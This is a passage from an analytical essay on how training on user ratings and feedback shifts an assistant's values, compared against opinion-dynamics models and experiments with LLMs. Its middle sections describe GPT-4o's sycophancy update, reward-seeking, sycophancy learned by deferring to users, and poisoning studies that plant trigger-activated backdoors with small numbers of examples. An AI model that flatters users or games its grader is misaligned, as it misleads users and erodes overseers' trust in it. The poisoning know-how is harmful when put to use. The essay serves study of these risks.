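In the opinion models, each update moves the assistant part of the way towards the weighted mean of its users' opinions. Averaging describes training on example answers fairly well, but not training on ratings. With ratings, the developer instead fits a score to them and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more common. This can move the assistant far past the average, to where it almost always gives an answer that only a small majority prefers.

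### From ratings to an update

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a numerical reward r, so that the rewards match people's choices as closely as possible. The standard formula, known as Bradley–Terry, makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

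P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, the earlier version from which training penalises departure. Write π(y) for the probability that the new model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability in the reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − τ × average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

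where both averages run over the new model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ. Its coefficient τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger τ holds the new model closer to the reference.

The best solution has a simple form. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

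π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a question has two answers, a blunt one (A) at 1 on the value scale and a reassuring one (B) at 0. The model's value position is then the probability that it gives A. If 60% of users prefer A, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A (its probability divided by B's) by exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would give A 98% of the time after training, whereas averaging would put it at 60%.

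In general, if a share q of users prefers A, training multiplies the odds of A by (q/(1 − q)) raised to the power 1/τ. The table shows the result for a model that started at even odds.

| Share preferring A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

At τ = 1 the model reproduces its users' split exactly, so averaging is a special case. Any smaller τ amplifies the majority. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the weighted mean was 0.70 when counting feedback by volume and 0.53 when counting each person equally. If those figures are the shares of users who prefer that the agent act without asking, at τ = 0.1 the agent acts without asking over 99.9% of the time under the first count and 77% of the time under the second.

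The starting point still matters. A model that gave A only 1% of the time would reach 37% after the same training on a 60% majority. The developer's choice to keep the original reference model or replace it with each new version determines whether further rounds erase the remaining difference.

### More than two answers

Most prompts have many possible answers, and developers usually pool everyone's comparisons of them and fit a single reward to the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) showed that the rewards then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. At the best fit, the number of wins the rewards predict for each answer equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so if every pair comes up equally often, an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

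*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of users rank a blunt answer first, a gentle one second and an evasive one last, while the other 40% rank gentle first, evasive second and blunt last. Blunt beats each rival with 60% of the vote, but gentle beats evasive unanimously, so gentle wins 70% of its comparisons overall and gets the highest reward. With τ = 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities for the three answers gives the gentle one about 95% of the time. If users had never compared the evasive answer with the others, the model would give the blunt one 98% of the time.

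So the result depends on which answers people compare. In an election the candidates are fixed before anyone votes, but a continually learning assistant writes the answers that users compare, and its latest training changes what it writes. A habit of producing evasive answers could therefore affect which of the other answers wins, even if no user likes the evasive ones.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about receiving information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives them too little weight. To use invented numbers, suppose eight students each gain 1 unit of benefit from a short answer, and two each gain 10 from a longer one that covers the grants. The longer answer produces more total benefit, 20 units against 8, but the short one wins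 80% of the votes and ends up with nearly all of the model's probability.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies distortion, a concept from voting theory, to this problem. Distortion measures how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. In the grant example, the ratio is 20 to 8, or 2.5. If the two students each gained 100 units, the ratio would be 25, but the votes would be the same.

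Averaging positions doesn't measure need either, but it does account for distance, so a user at an extreme moves the mean more than one near the centre. Votes between pairs of answers mostly don't reflect distance. In the earlier example, the five users are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If answers come evenly from the whole scale and each user prefers whichever is closer to their own position, the Borda count is highest at 0.30, the middle user's position, although the mean is 0.46. Moving the last user from 0.9 to 1.0 would raise the mean but not change the winner.

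### How far real training moves a model's values

The closed form describes where training would finish if it reached its optimum, but real training often stops well short. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through the two usual stages of training after pretraining. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns from comparisons. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

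Training models to imitate example responses changed their values quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. In both cases, the models took on the mix of stances in their training examples.

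Imitation training raises the probability of the example answers. A perfectly fitted model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the data, as averaging would lead us to expect. If 60% of the examples for a prompt are blunt, the model is blunt 60% of the time. Training on answers that users have written or edited is therefore much closer to the averaging model than training on thumbs-up clicks.

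Comparisons from two popular datasets usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal. That description fits abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method, better than climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. They say the effect was generally small because the preferred and rejected answers often differed in style but seldom in stance, so the ratings contained little information about values.

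To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and always marked the same side as preferred. The result depended on the training method. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the separate reward model and KL penalty described above, support on immigration changed by 0.00 when the pairs favoured support and by −0.02 when they favoured opposition. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same closed form but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, support rose by 0.53 when the pairs favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the pairs favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way towards it.

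The PPO result is a reason not to take the 98% in the two-answer example literally. Completely one-sided comparisons should have produced a large shift, but they produced almost none. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and PPO moved the model further when they weakened that penalty. With DPO, by contrast, they report less drift with a smaller KL coefficient. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so it seems that at least one of them was far from reaching it.

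### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed assistant's values is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the version released on 24 and 25 April was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users rather than be candid. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

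OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published guidelines. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresh data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

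The closed form shows how reweighting could have a large effect. OpenAI gives no figures, so suppose that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 0.40 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.16 higher overall, and with τ = 0.1 a model that was equally likely to give either answer becomes candid 83% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight and users behave the same way, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher and the model is candid only 38% of the time.

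OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the clicks were misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

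By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

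GPT-4o moved towards what its users rewarded, which may have been far from what they believed. A person can believe that an assistant should tell people unwelcome truths and still click thumbs-up when it praises their business plan. The averaging rule gets the direction of GPT-4o's update right if u_i is the position the user rewards with clicks, but wrong if u_i is the user's considered position.

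Using one number for a model's position can also hide sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with both supporters and opponents of immigration, so its average position might not change at all. To detect the shift, a developer would have to ask the same question with different opinions attached, or use prompts like those in the earlier example, where the user clearly hopes for reassurance. Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on user feedback could learn to treat a few susceptible users differently from the rest, which an average over all users would hide almost completely.

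### Drift as selection

Biologists explain this kind of change by selection, which shifts a population's average by making some variants more common than others. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from 2026, applied the idea to two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. It first trained them to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. It measured the insecure-code models' values by asking about their coding habits and scoring how insecure the answers were. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those two. The judge was usually another language model, so the experiment had no human users.

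Two measurements forecast most of the drift. One is the spread of the value among the six answers, measured as a standard deviation. The other is the agreement between the judge's preferences and the value, measured as a correlation. The predicted change is

change in value ≈ spread × agreement.

For example, if the spread is 0.20 and the agreement is 0.50, the kept answers should average 0.10 higher than all six, and training should move the model to about their level. Breeders use a similar equation with an extra factor for how strict the selection is. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best two of six makes that factor about 0.95, which is close to 1 and may be why the formula works without it.

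Across 340 rounds, the average of the kept answers predicted the next value with a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for no change. Most of the remaining error arose because agreement changed during a run as the model's answers changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this was enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

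Averaging pulls a model harder the further it is from its users, while selection pulls it harder the more its own answers vary. Whether the two end in the same place depends on what users prefer. If users prefer answers near a certain level, say 0.60, the pull of selection shrinks to zero as the model reaches that level, so the model ends up about where averaging would take it. But if users always prefer the more agreeable of two answers, selection keeps moving the model until its answers no longer differ. Sycophancy is probably closer to this second case.

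A trait can also spread when nobody rewards it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the change in a trait from the Price equation of evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that an observer can score from the text alone, the change in its average level is exactly the covariance of ω and s. If 20% of answers flatter the user and an update makes each of them 10% more likely, the covariance is 0.20 × 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.02, and flattery rises to 22%. The equation holds whatever the reason for the increase, which might be that flattering answers were correct more often.

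Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. If the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow almost all of them, including wrong ones. If they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not learn this habit. With four options, random guessing is also right 25% of the time, so the model learned to defer only when suggestions were more accurate than guessing. The sum of the covariances over training was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

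This gives a second route to sycophancy, in which users reward accuracy and the model learns to defer to them because they are often right. But the Price equation only accounts for changes between two existing versions of the model. Forecasting later versions requires further assumptions about how ω and s will change, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let developers remove the cause of a bad trait, and to replace today's mostly qualitative arguments about such causes.

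One concern is reward-seeking, where a model learns to produce whatever its grader rewards, even when that conflicts with the intended task. Such a model would follow its users only to the extent that the grader's rewards did. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In experiments, Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of it in versions of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

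### Small amounts of harmful data

If training on feedback behaved like averaging, a group with 1% of the training weight would have 1% of the influence. Experiments with deliberately harmful feedback, known as poisoning, contradict this. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what a single ordinary user could do to a 7-billion-parameter model through ratings alone. When 200 of 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned, the rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

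The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the unpoisoned model chose the false claim 34% of the time, while a model trained with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones chose it 73% of the time. If the poisoned ratings had influenced the model only in proportion to their 1% share, the rate would have stayed below 35%.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings had little effect because they concerned other subjects and so did not counteract the attack. If so, the main mistake in the averaging model is to use the attacker's share of all feedback, which was 1%, instead of the attacker's share of feedback on the targeted question, which was nearly all of it. A value question that few users raise would be vulnerable in the same way, while other users' ratings would work against an attack on a question that comes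 up in thousands of conversations a day.

The effect was weaker in free-form answers. False facts and news seldom appeared outside multiple-choice questions, reaching only 16% of free-form answers even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. However, the model produced an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues infer that feedback shifts a model more easily between things it already does than to something new. With DPO, the multiple-choice figure for invented animals was about 11%. This looks much weaker than their main result, though they call it comparable.

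Other research also suggests that the effect of poisoned data depends sometimes on the number of examples and sometimes on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The number was nearly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside others in which the share did matter. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every prompt.

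Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming its evaluation. With only those examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the trigger was present, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. With a training set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were poisoned, 15.7% were misaligned. Without the trigger, the rate stayed near that of the untrained model. In a harmless version, 5,000 examples meant to teach the model to answer in German had no effect alone, but with 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present.

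Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast that helps the model connect the behaviour with the trigger. Adding clean examples helped only when there was enough poisoned data, about 500 examples in the German test. The experiments used small models and data designed for the purpose, and nobody has shown the effect in ordinary user feedback. But they contradict a basic assumption of averaging, that the effect of a mixture is the weighted sum of the effects of its parts. A developer who trained a test model only on a suspicious batch of feedback could find nothing wrong, then get a different result after mixing the batch with the rest. A fixed set of test prompts would probably miss the change too, unless one of them contained the trigger.

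### Which predictions survive

The averaging model's most useful prediction is that people who supply more feedback have more influence, and this still holds when a developer pools ratings. The size of their influence depends on how evenly the other users are split. With two answers, an even starting point and τ = 0.1, a small change in the share of users who prefer one answer changes the model's probability of giving that answer by about ten times as much, if users are nearly tied. Suppose stubborn users who always choose A supply 5% of the comparisons. When 80% of the other users prefer B, the stubborn users have practically no effect. When the others split 49 to 51 between A and B, the stubborn users raise the model's probability of answering A from 0.40 to 0.65.

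When a model is trained on feedback, a stubborn group on one side can need a minimum share of the comparisons to capture it, even if the other users only follow the model. Under averaging, any share is eventually enough, even 0.1%. Suppose the developer retrains the model on two answers each round, always from the same even reference model and with τ = 0.1. Each ordinary user prefers A with a probability equal to their position, and moves a little towards the model after each round. If ordinary users start at 0.45, a stubborn group that always chooses A needs about 8% of the comparisons. With more than that, the model and its users end up close to 1, and with less they end up close to 0. If ordinary users start at 0.30, as in the earlier capture examples, the group needs about 26%.

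Training on ratings can therefore create a tipping point, which averaging does not have. This would protect an assistant from small groups when most users clearly lean the other way, but would make it easier for those groups to capture the assistant when users are almost evenly split. It also would not protect minority preferences. In the second case, users who began with a 30% preference for A would lose it even though the stubborn group failed. The PPO result suggests that real training may approach either extreme much more slowly than this calculation implies.

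Averaging is still a reasonable first approximation of short-term drift if the developer trains on example answers, or if users want a particular level of a trait and rate answers by how close they come to it. In those cases, users' weights should be based on their feedback on the question being modeled, and their positions on what they reward. If users always reward more of a trait, the weighted mean of their stated opinions could be a poor guide to where the model will stop drifting.

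## How well do these models predict language models and people in experiments?

Several research groups have compared opinion models with the behavior of language models and people. Almost all studied opinions that change within a conversation or a simulated network while the language models' weights stay fixed. The results therefore apply most directly to assistants with shared memory, because their copies also influence each other through text. They are weaker evidence about an assistant whose developer keeps updating its weights.

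### Networks of language models

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents. All the agents in a network ran on the same language model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family. Each agent began with an assigned stance, then read a few of its neighbours' posts and wrote its own. Software compared every post with a reference text for each side and scored it from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour).

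The researchers then looked for the rule that best predicted how opinions would change. In the symbols of the earlier sections, their fullest version (leaving out an optional preference for like-minded neighbours) is

u_i(t+1) = p ū_i(t) + q u_i(t) + θ u_i(0) + κa

where ū_i is the average opinion of agent i's neighbours and the four weights p, q, θ and κ sum to 1. Setting κ to zero gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and setting θ to zero as well gives DeGroot's. The last term is an anchor that pulls every agent towards the same position a, whatever its assigned stance. It represents a leaning of the language model itself.

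Plain averaging predicted the discussions badly. Adding a pull towards starting opinions or a preference for like-minded neighbours hardly helped. Adding the anchor cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. It also improved predictions for Gemma 3, except on climate change, where plain averaging was already accurate. The anchor barely improved predictions of how widely opinions spread around the average.

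The table shows four of the nine fits. The last column gives the position where a group would settle if all its agents started at −0.50.

| Model and topic | Neighbours' weight, p | Anchor's weight, κ | Anchor position, a | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.165 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.371 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
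| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

In every case, agents that start moderately opposed end up in favour, close to the language model's own position. In all nine fits, the starting opinions contribute at most 12% of the final position. The influence of neighbours varies much more. In the gun control discussions, the anchor had about 70 times the neighbours' weight for Llama 3.1, but about the same weight for Gemma 3. For several combinations of model and topic, a rule with no social influence made the most accurate predictions on at least one measure.

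Probine and colleagues warn that the anchor term may also reflect effects of the prompts and the scoring. For example, the software scored an agent's instructions until the agent had posted, so a difference in style between instructions and posts could look like movement towards a shared position.

### Opinions that leave their starting range

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. If three agents give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, repeated averaging keeps all three between 0.30 and 0.40. The same limits hold in the Friedkin–Johnsen model and under bounded confidence, because the first only adds starting opinions to the average and the second only leaves some opinions out. When each opinion consists of several numbers, such as the probabilities of several diseases, the opinions stay within the convex hull of the starting opinions,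 which is the set of all their possible weighted averages.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that discussions between language models can break this convex-hull bound. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring and asked them to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. In some runs, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value any copy had started with.

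Their explanation gives each agent a hidden anchor a_i:

u_i(t+1) = u_i(t) + α(u_j(t) − u_i(t)) + κ_i(a_i − u_i(t))

where j is the neighbour that agent i can see and α is the strength of the neighbour's pull. If all three agents have reached 0.40 and their anchors are at 0.80, then with κ = 0.34, about the average strength in the fits, they move to 0.536 in the next round.

A rule with extra hidden positions will nearly always fit past data better, so Pokharel and Dantu also tested the anchored rule on runs left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 44% of the variation in how far agents moved, compared with about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. For Qwen3-32B, each of the three rules explained 8–10%. For gpt-oss-20b, the two classical rules explained 12–13%, while the anchored rule did worse than a constant prediction of the average movement. Pokharel and Dantu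 conclude that gpt-oss-20b essentially follows simple averaging, but a rule that explains only about an eighth of the variation does not describe the movement closely.

The anchors influenced answers about equally strongly in all three models. Llama's agents moved outside the range of their first answers because their anchors lay far from those answers. Since a diagnosis has a correct answer, these anchors may partly reflect agents reasoning better when they reconsider. Questions of value might not produce the same effect.

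### Different language models follow different rules

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran the same discussion with six language models, some of them recent. Ten agents with different personas debated subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and filled in a six-question survey after each round. They compared how well DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen, bounded confidence and a few other rules fitted the answers, penalizing rules with more adjustable parameters. They also ran a control in which the agents only repeated the survey. The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

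| Language model | Spread after surveys only | Spread after discussion | Best-fitting rule for the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Pull towards the two extremes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | Pull towards one common position |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
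| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Unclear |

The control, in which agents heard from no one, makes the good fits harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5's agents came close to agreement during the discussion, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes their path well. But they converged just as far in the control, so a model of social influence can fit opinion changes that social influence didn't cause. GPT-4.1's agents drifted apart in the control, but discussion kept them together.

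The fitted rules also predicted whole runs from their starting opinions better for some language models than for others. Their error was lower than that of a no-change forecast by 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 25% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. Bounded confidence was not the best rule for any language model with a clear result. On a second topic, the four-day week, the language models kept roughly the same order from most to least divided, but the best rule changed for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

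The Friedkin–Johnsen model's success here seems to conflict with Probine and colleagues' finding that starting opinions hardly matter, but the two studies used different language models and measured opinions differently. They also may not have compared the same alternatives, because the rules that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues list don't seem to include one that combines starting opinions with a shared anchor.

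Discussion had a clearer effect when the agents had strongly committed personas, five on each side. In the surveys-only control, every agent of the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, all of GPT-4.1's agents still did, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's did. The average opinion of GPT-4.1's subsidy supporters rose from 0.67 to 0.91, which also breaks the convex-hull bound because no persona had started beyond 0.7. Peer pressure probably didn't cause this rise, because GPT-4.1's agents ended even further apart without discussion. All these results come from small groups and three to five repeats per condition.

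A language model can also distort a population's values without much measurable drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B had the highest rate of drift among the models tested, but only 6.4% of its simulated people changed their values between their first two conversations and their full history. Many people with moderate profiles still ended up with more traditional, survival-centred values than their profiles specified. As the title suggests, much of the distortion was probably there from the first conversation, so comparing later conversations with the first would miss it.

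### What one message does

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested three language models in single exchanges about remote work. On a scale from −1 to 1, an agent was most likely to change its stance when the message was 0.4 to 0.6 away from its own view. At the maximum distance of 2, the chance of a change was still 8% to 24%, depending on the model. Influence fell off more gradually than in bounded confidence models, which assume that it stops at a fixed distance.

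Agents told that they were very set in their views still changed their stance after 33% to 51% of messages, compared with 64% to 78% for the most open agents. A simulated zealot would therefore need a fixed script, not just a stubborn persona.

Agents sometimes moved in a direction that no averaging model can produce. After a message from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. After a more moderate message from their own side, they became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. Tone also affected how far agents moved. When a supporter of remote work added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, opponents moved towards the supporter by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.23. A model that represents each message only by its position can't predict that difference.

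### A single model in a long conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the other model used facts to persuade it. Reading long political texts had a smaller effect, with models changing from 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 27.2% (Grok 4) of their answers on political questions.

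Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, for example by checking which tool a model chose for a task. GPT-5's choices changed in about 40% of cases after a debate. In longer tests of persuasion, stated views mostly shifted within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who only asked for the model's opinion could therefore conclude too early that the model had stopped changing.

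Averaging explains part of this pattern. The language models moved further after reading conservative texts than progressive ones, which the researchers attribute to the models starting out progressive and so having more room to move toward conservative views. But masking up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently shrink the shifts, so the language models seem to have absorbed the general slant of the texts. Opinion models that follow one question at a time can't represent this kind of spillover.

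The safety questions came from cases where one model complied with a request and the other refused, so answers to them probably changed more than answers to typical questions would. The percentages may also include answers that would have varied anyway. Geng and colleagues did not test how long the shifts last.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation levels off instead of growing without limit. They measured how far a model's word choices departed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying true to the original task. If D(t) is this distance at turn t, their recurrence is

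D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − r(t)

where g is the systematic change and r is the effect of any reminder of the task. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, the distance settles near the level where g is zero. To find that level, they fitted a straight line, change = c + bD, which crosses zero at D = −c/b. For Llama-3.1-8B in a rewriting task, c was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4.

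They interpret a negative slope b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back to its equilibrium. But random variation around a fixed level would also produce a negative slope, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. If each turn's distance is independent of the last, the expected slope is −1, and three of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.05. A fourth, −2.44, would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and opposite in direction, so the equilibrium would be unstable. By comparison, the averaging rule with an update rate of 0.10 would give a slope of −0.10.

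The measured distance did not keep growing over about eight turns. Reminders reduced it by 6% to 12% in simulated conversations with shops and airlines. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly when the researchers added reminders. Dongre and colleagues studied loyalty to a task and left the connection with value drift to future work.

Even if drift levels off, the model may settle at the user's position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The models kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last in only 31.5% of conversations. When the simulated user had a definite opinion, the model moved to that opinion in 44% of conversations. Models typically began with a balanced answer, then drifted towards the user's side.

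### People and chatbots

People's positions seem much harder to shift than those of the models they talk to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 adults in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose their view. In one version, GPT-4o was also given their background and general opinions. A control group read a fixed opposing statement instead.

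| Group | People's average change | GPT-4o's average change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Changes are measured in points on a five-point scale and count movement in either direction. People who debated a chatbot did not change significantly more than people who read the statement. GPT-4o moved by more than a point, usually towards the participant. In the standard version, the average gap between GPT-4o and the participant fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points. Participants noticed some of this convergence but underestimated it.

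These figures give a rough idea of the two rates in a two-way averaging loop. GPT-4o's change was 34% of the initial gap, while the participants' change beyond that of the control group was about 3.5%. If those were η and β, the model's starting position would have only about 9% of the weight in an eventual consensus. The 34% figure probably overstates how easily users persuade the model, because GPT-4o was arguing for a view that its instructions had given it, and some of its movement may have been a return to its usual position.

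Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies change in both people and the chatbot, but the evidence is weak. People changed by almost the same amount with both chatbot versions. For GPT-4o, a simple comparison of the reported averages and standard deviations suggests that a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in ten.

A language model can also influence people through the messages they send each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed. In the main test, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism.

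To estimate the long-run effect, the researchers added this editing to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Suppose an edited post keeps a fraction m of the author's opinion u and takes the rest from a fixed position a, so that readers see mu + (1 − m)a. The language model then acts as a stubborn "invisible neighbor" to every user. If all users are equally stubborn and everyone gives as much influence as they receive, the average opinion eventually shifts by the one-off effect of editing, multiplied by

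(1 − θ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − m)).

For example, if users' opinions start at an average of 0.30, the model pulls towards 0.80 and m is 0.9, one round of editing raises the average expressed opinion by 0.05. With θ = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7, so the population's average opinion ends up 0.24 higher. In simulations on a real Twitter network where posts from 60% of users were edited, the shift reached 8.9 times the effect of one round of editing. Only the editing bias comes from an experiment with language models. The long-run shift is a calculation, and nobody measured whether real readers change their minds this way.

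A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it will edit other people's posts (the correlation was 0.41). For example, the models expressed positive views of atheism but made posts less favourable to it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a single instruction can create a bias. When Grok explained posts about abortion under X's published guidelines, it supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. This bias was no longer statistically significant after they removed a guideline that asked Grok to challenge mainstream narratives.

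### Why weight updates could behave differently

In most of the network experiments, the language model's own leanings shaped the outcome at least as much as the other agents did. Those leanings come largely from the weights, which the experiments kept fixed but training on feedback changes, so the results don't show that a continually learning assistant would resist its users. In such an assistant, the anchor a in Probine and colleagues' rule would also move, and the fits give no information about how.

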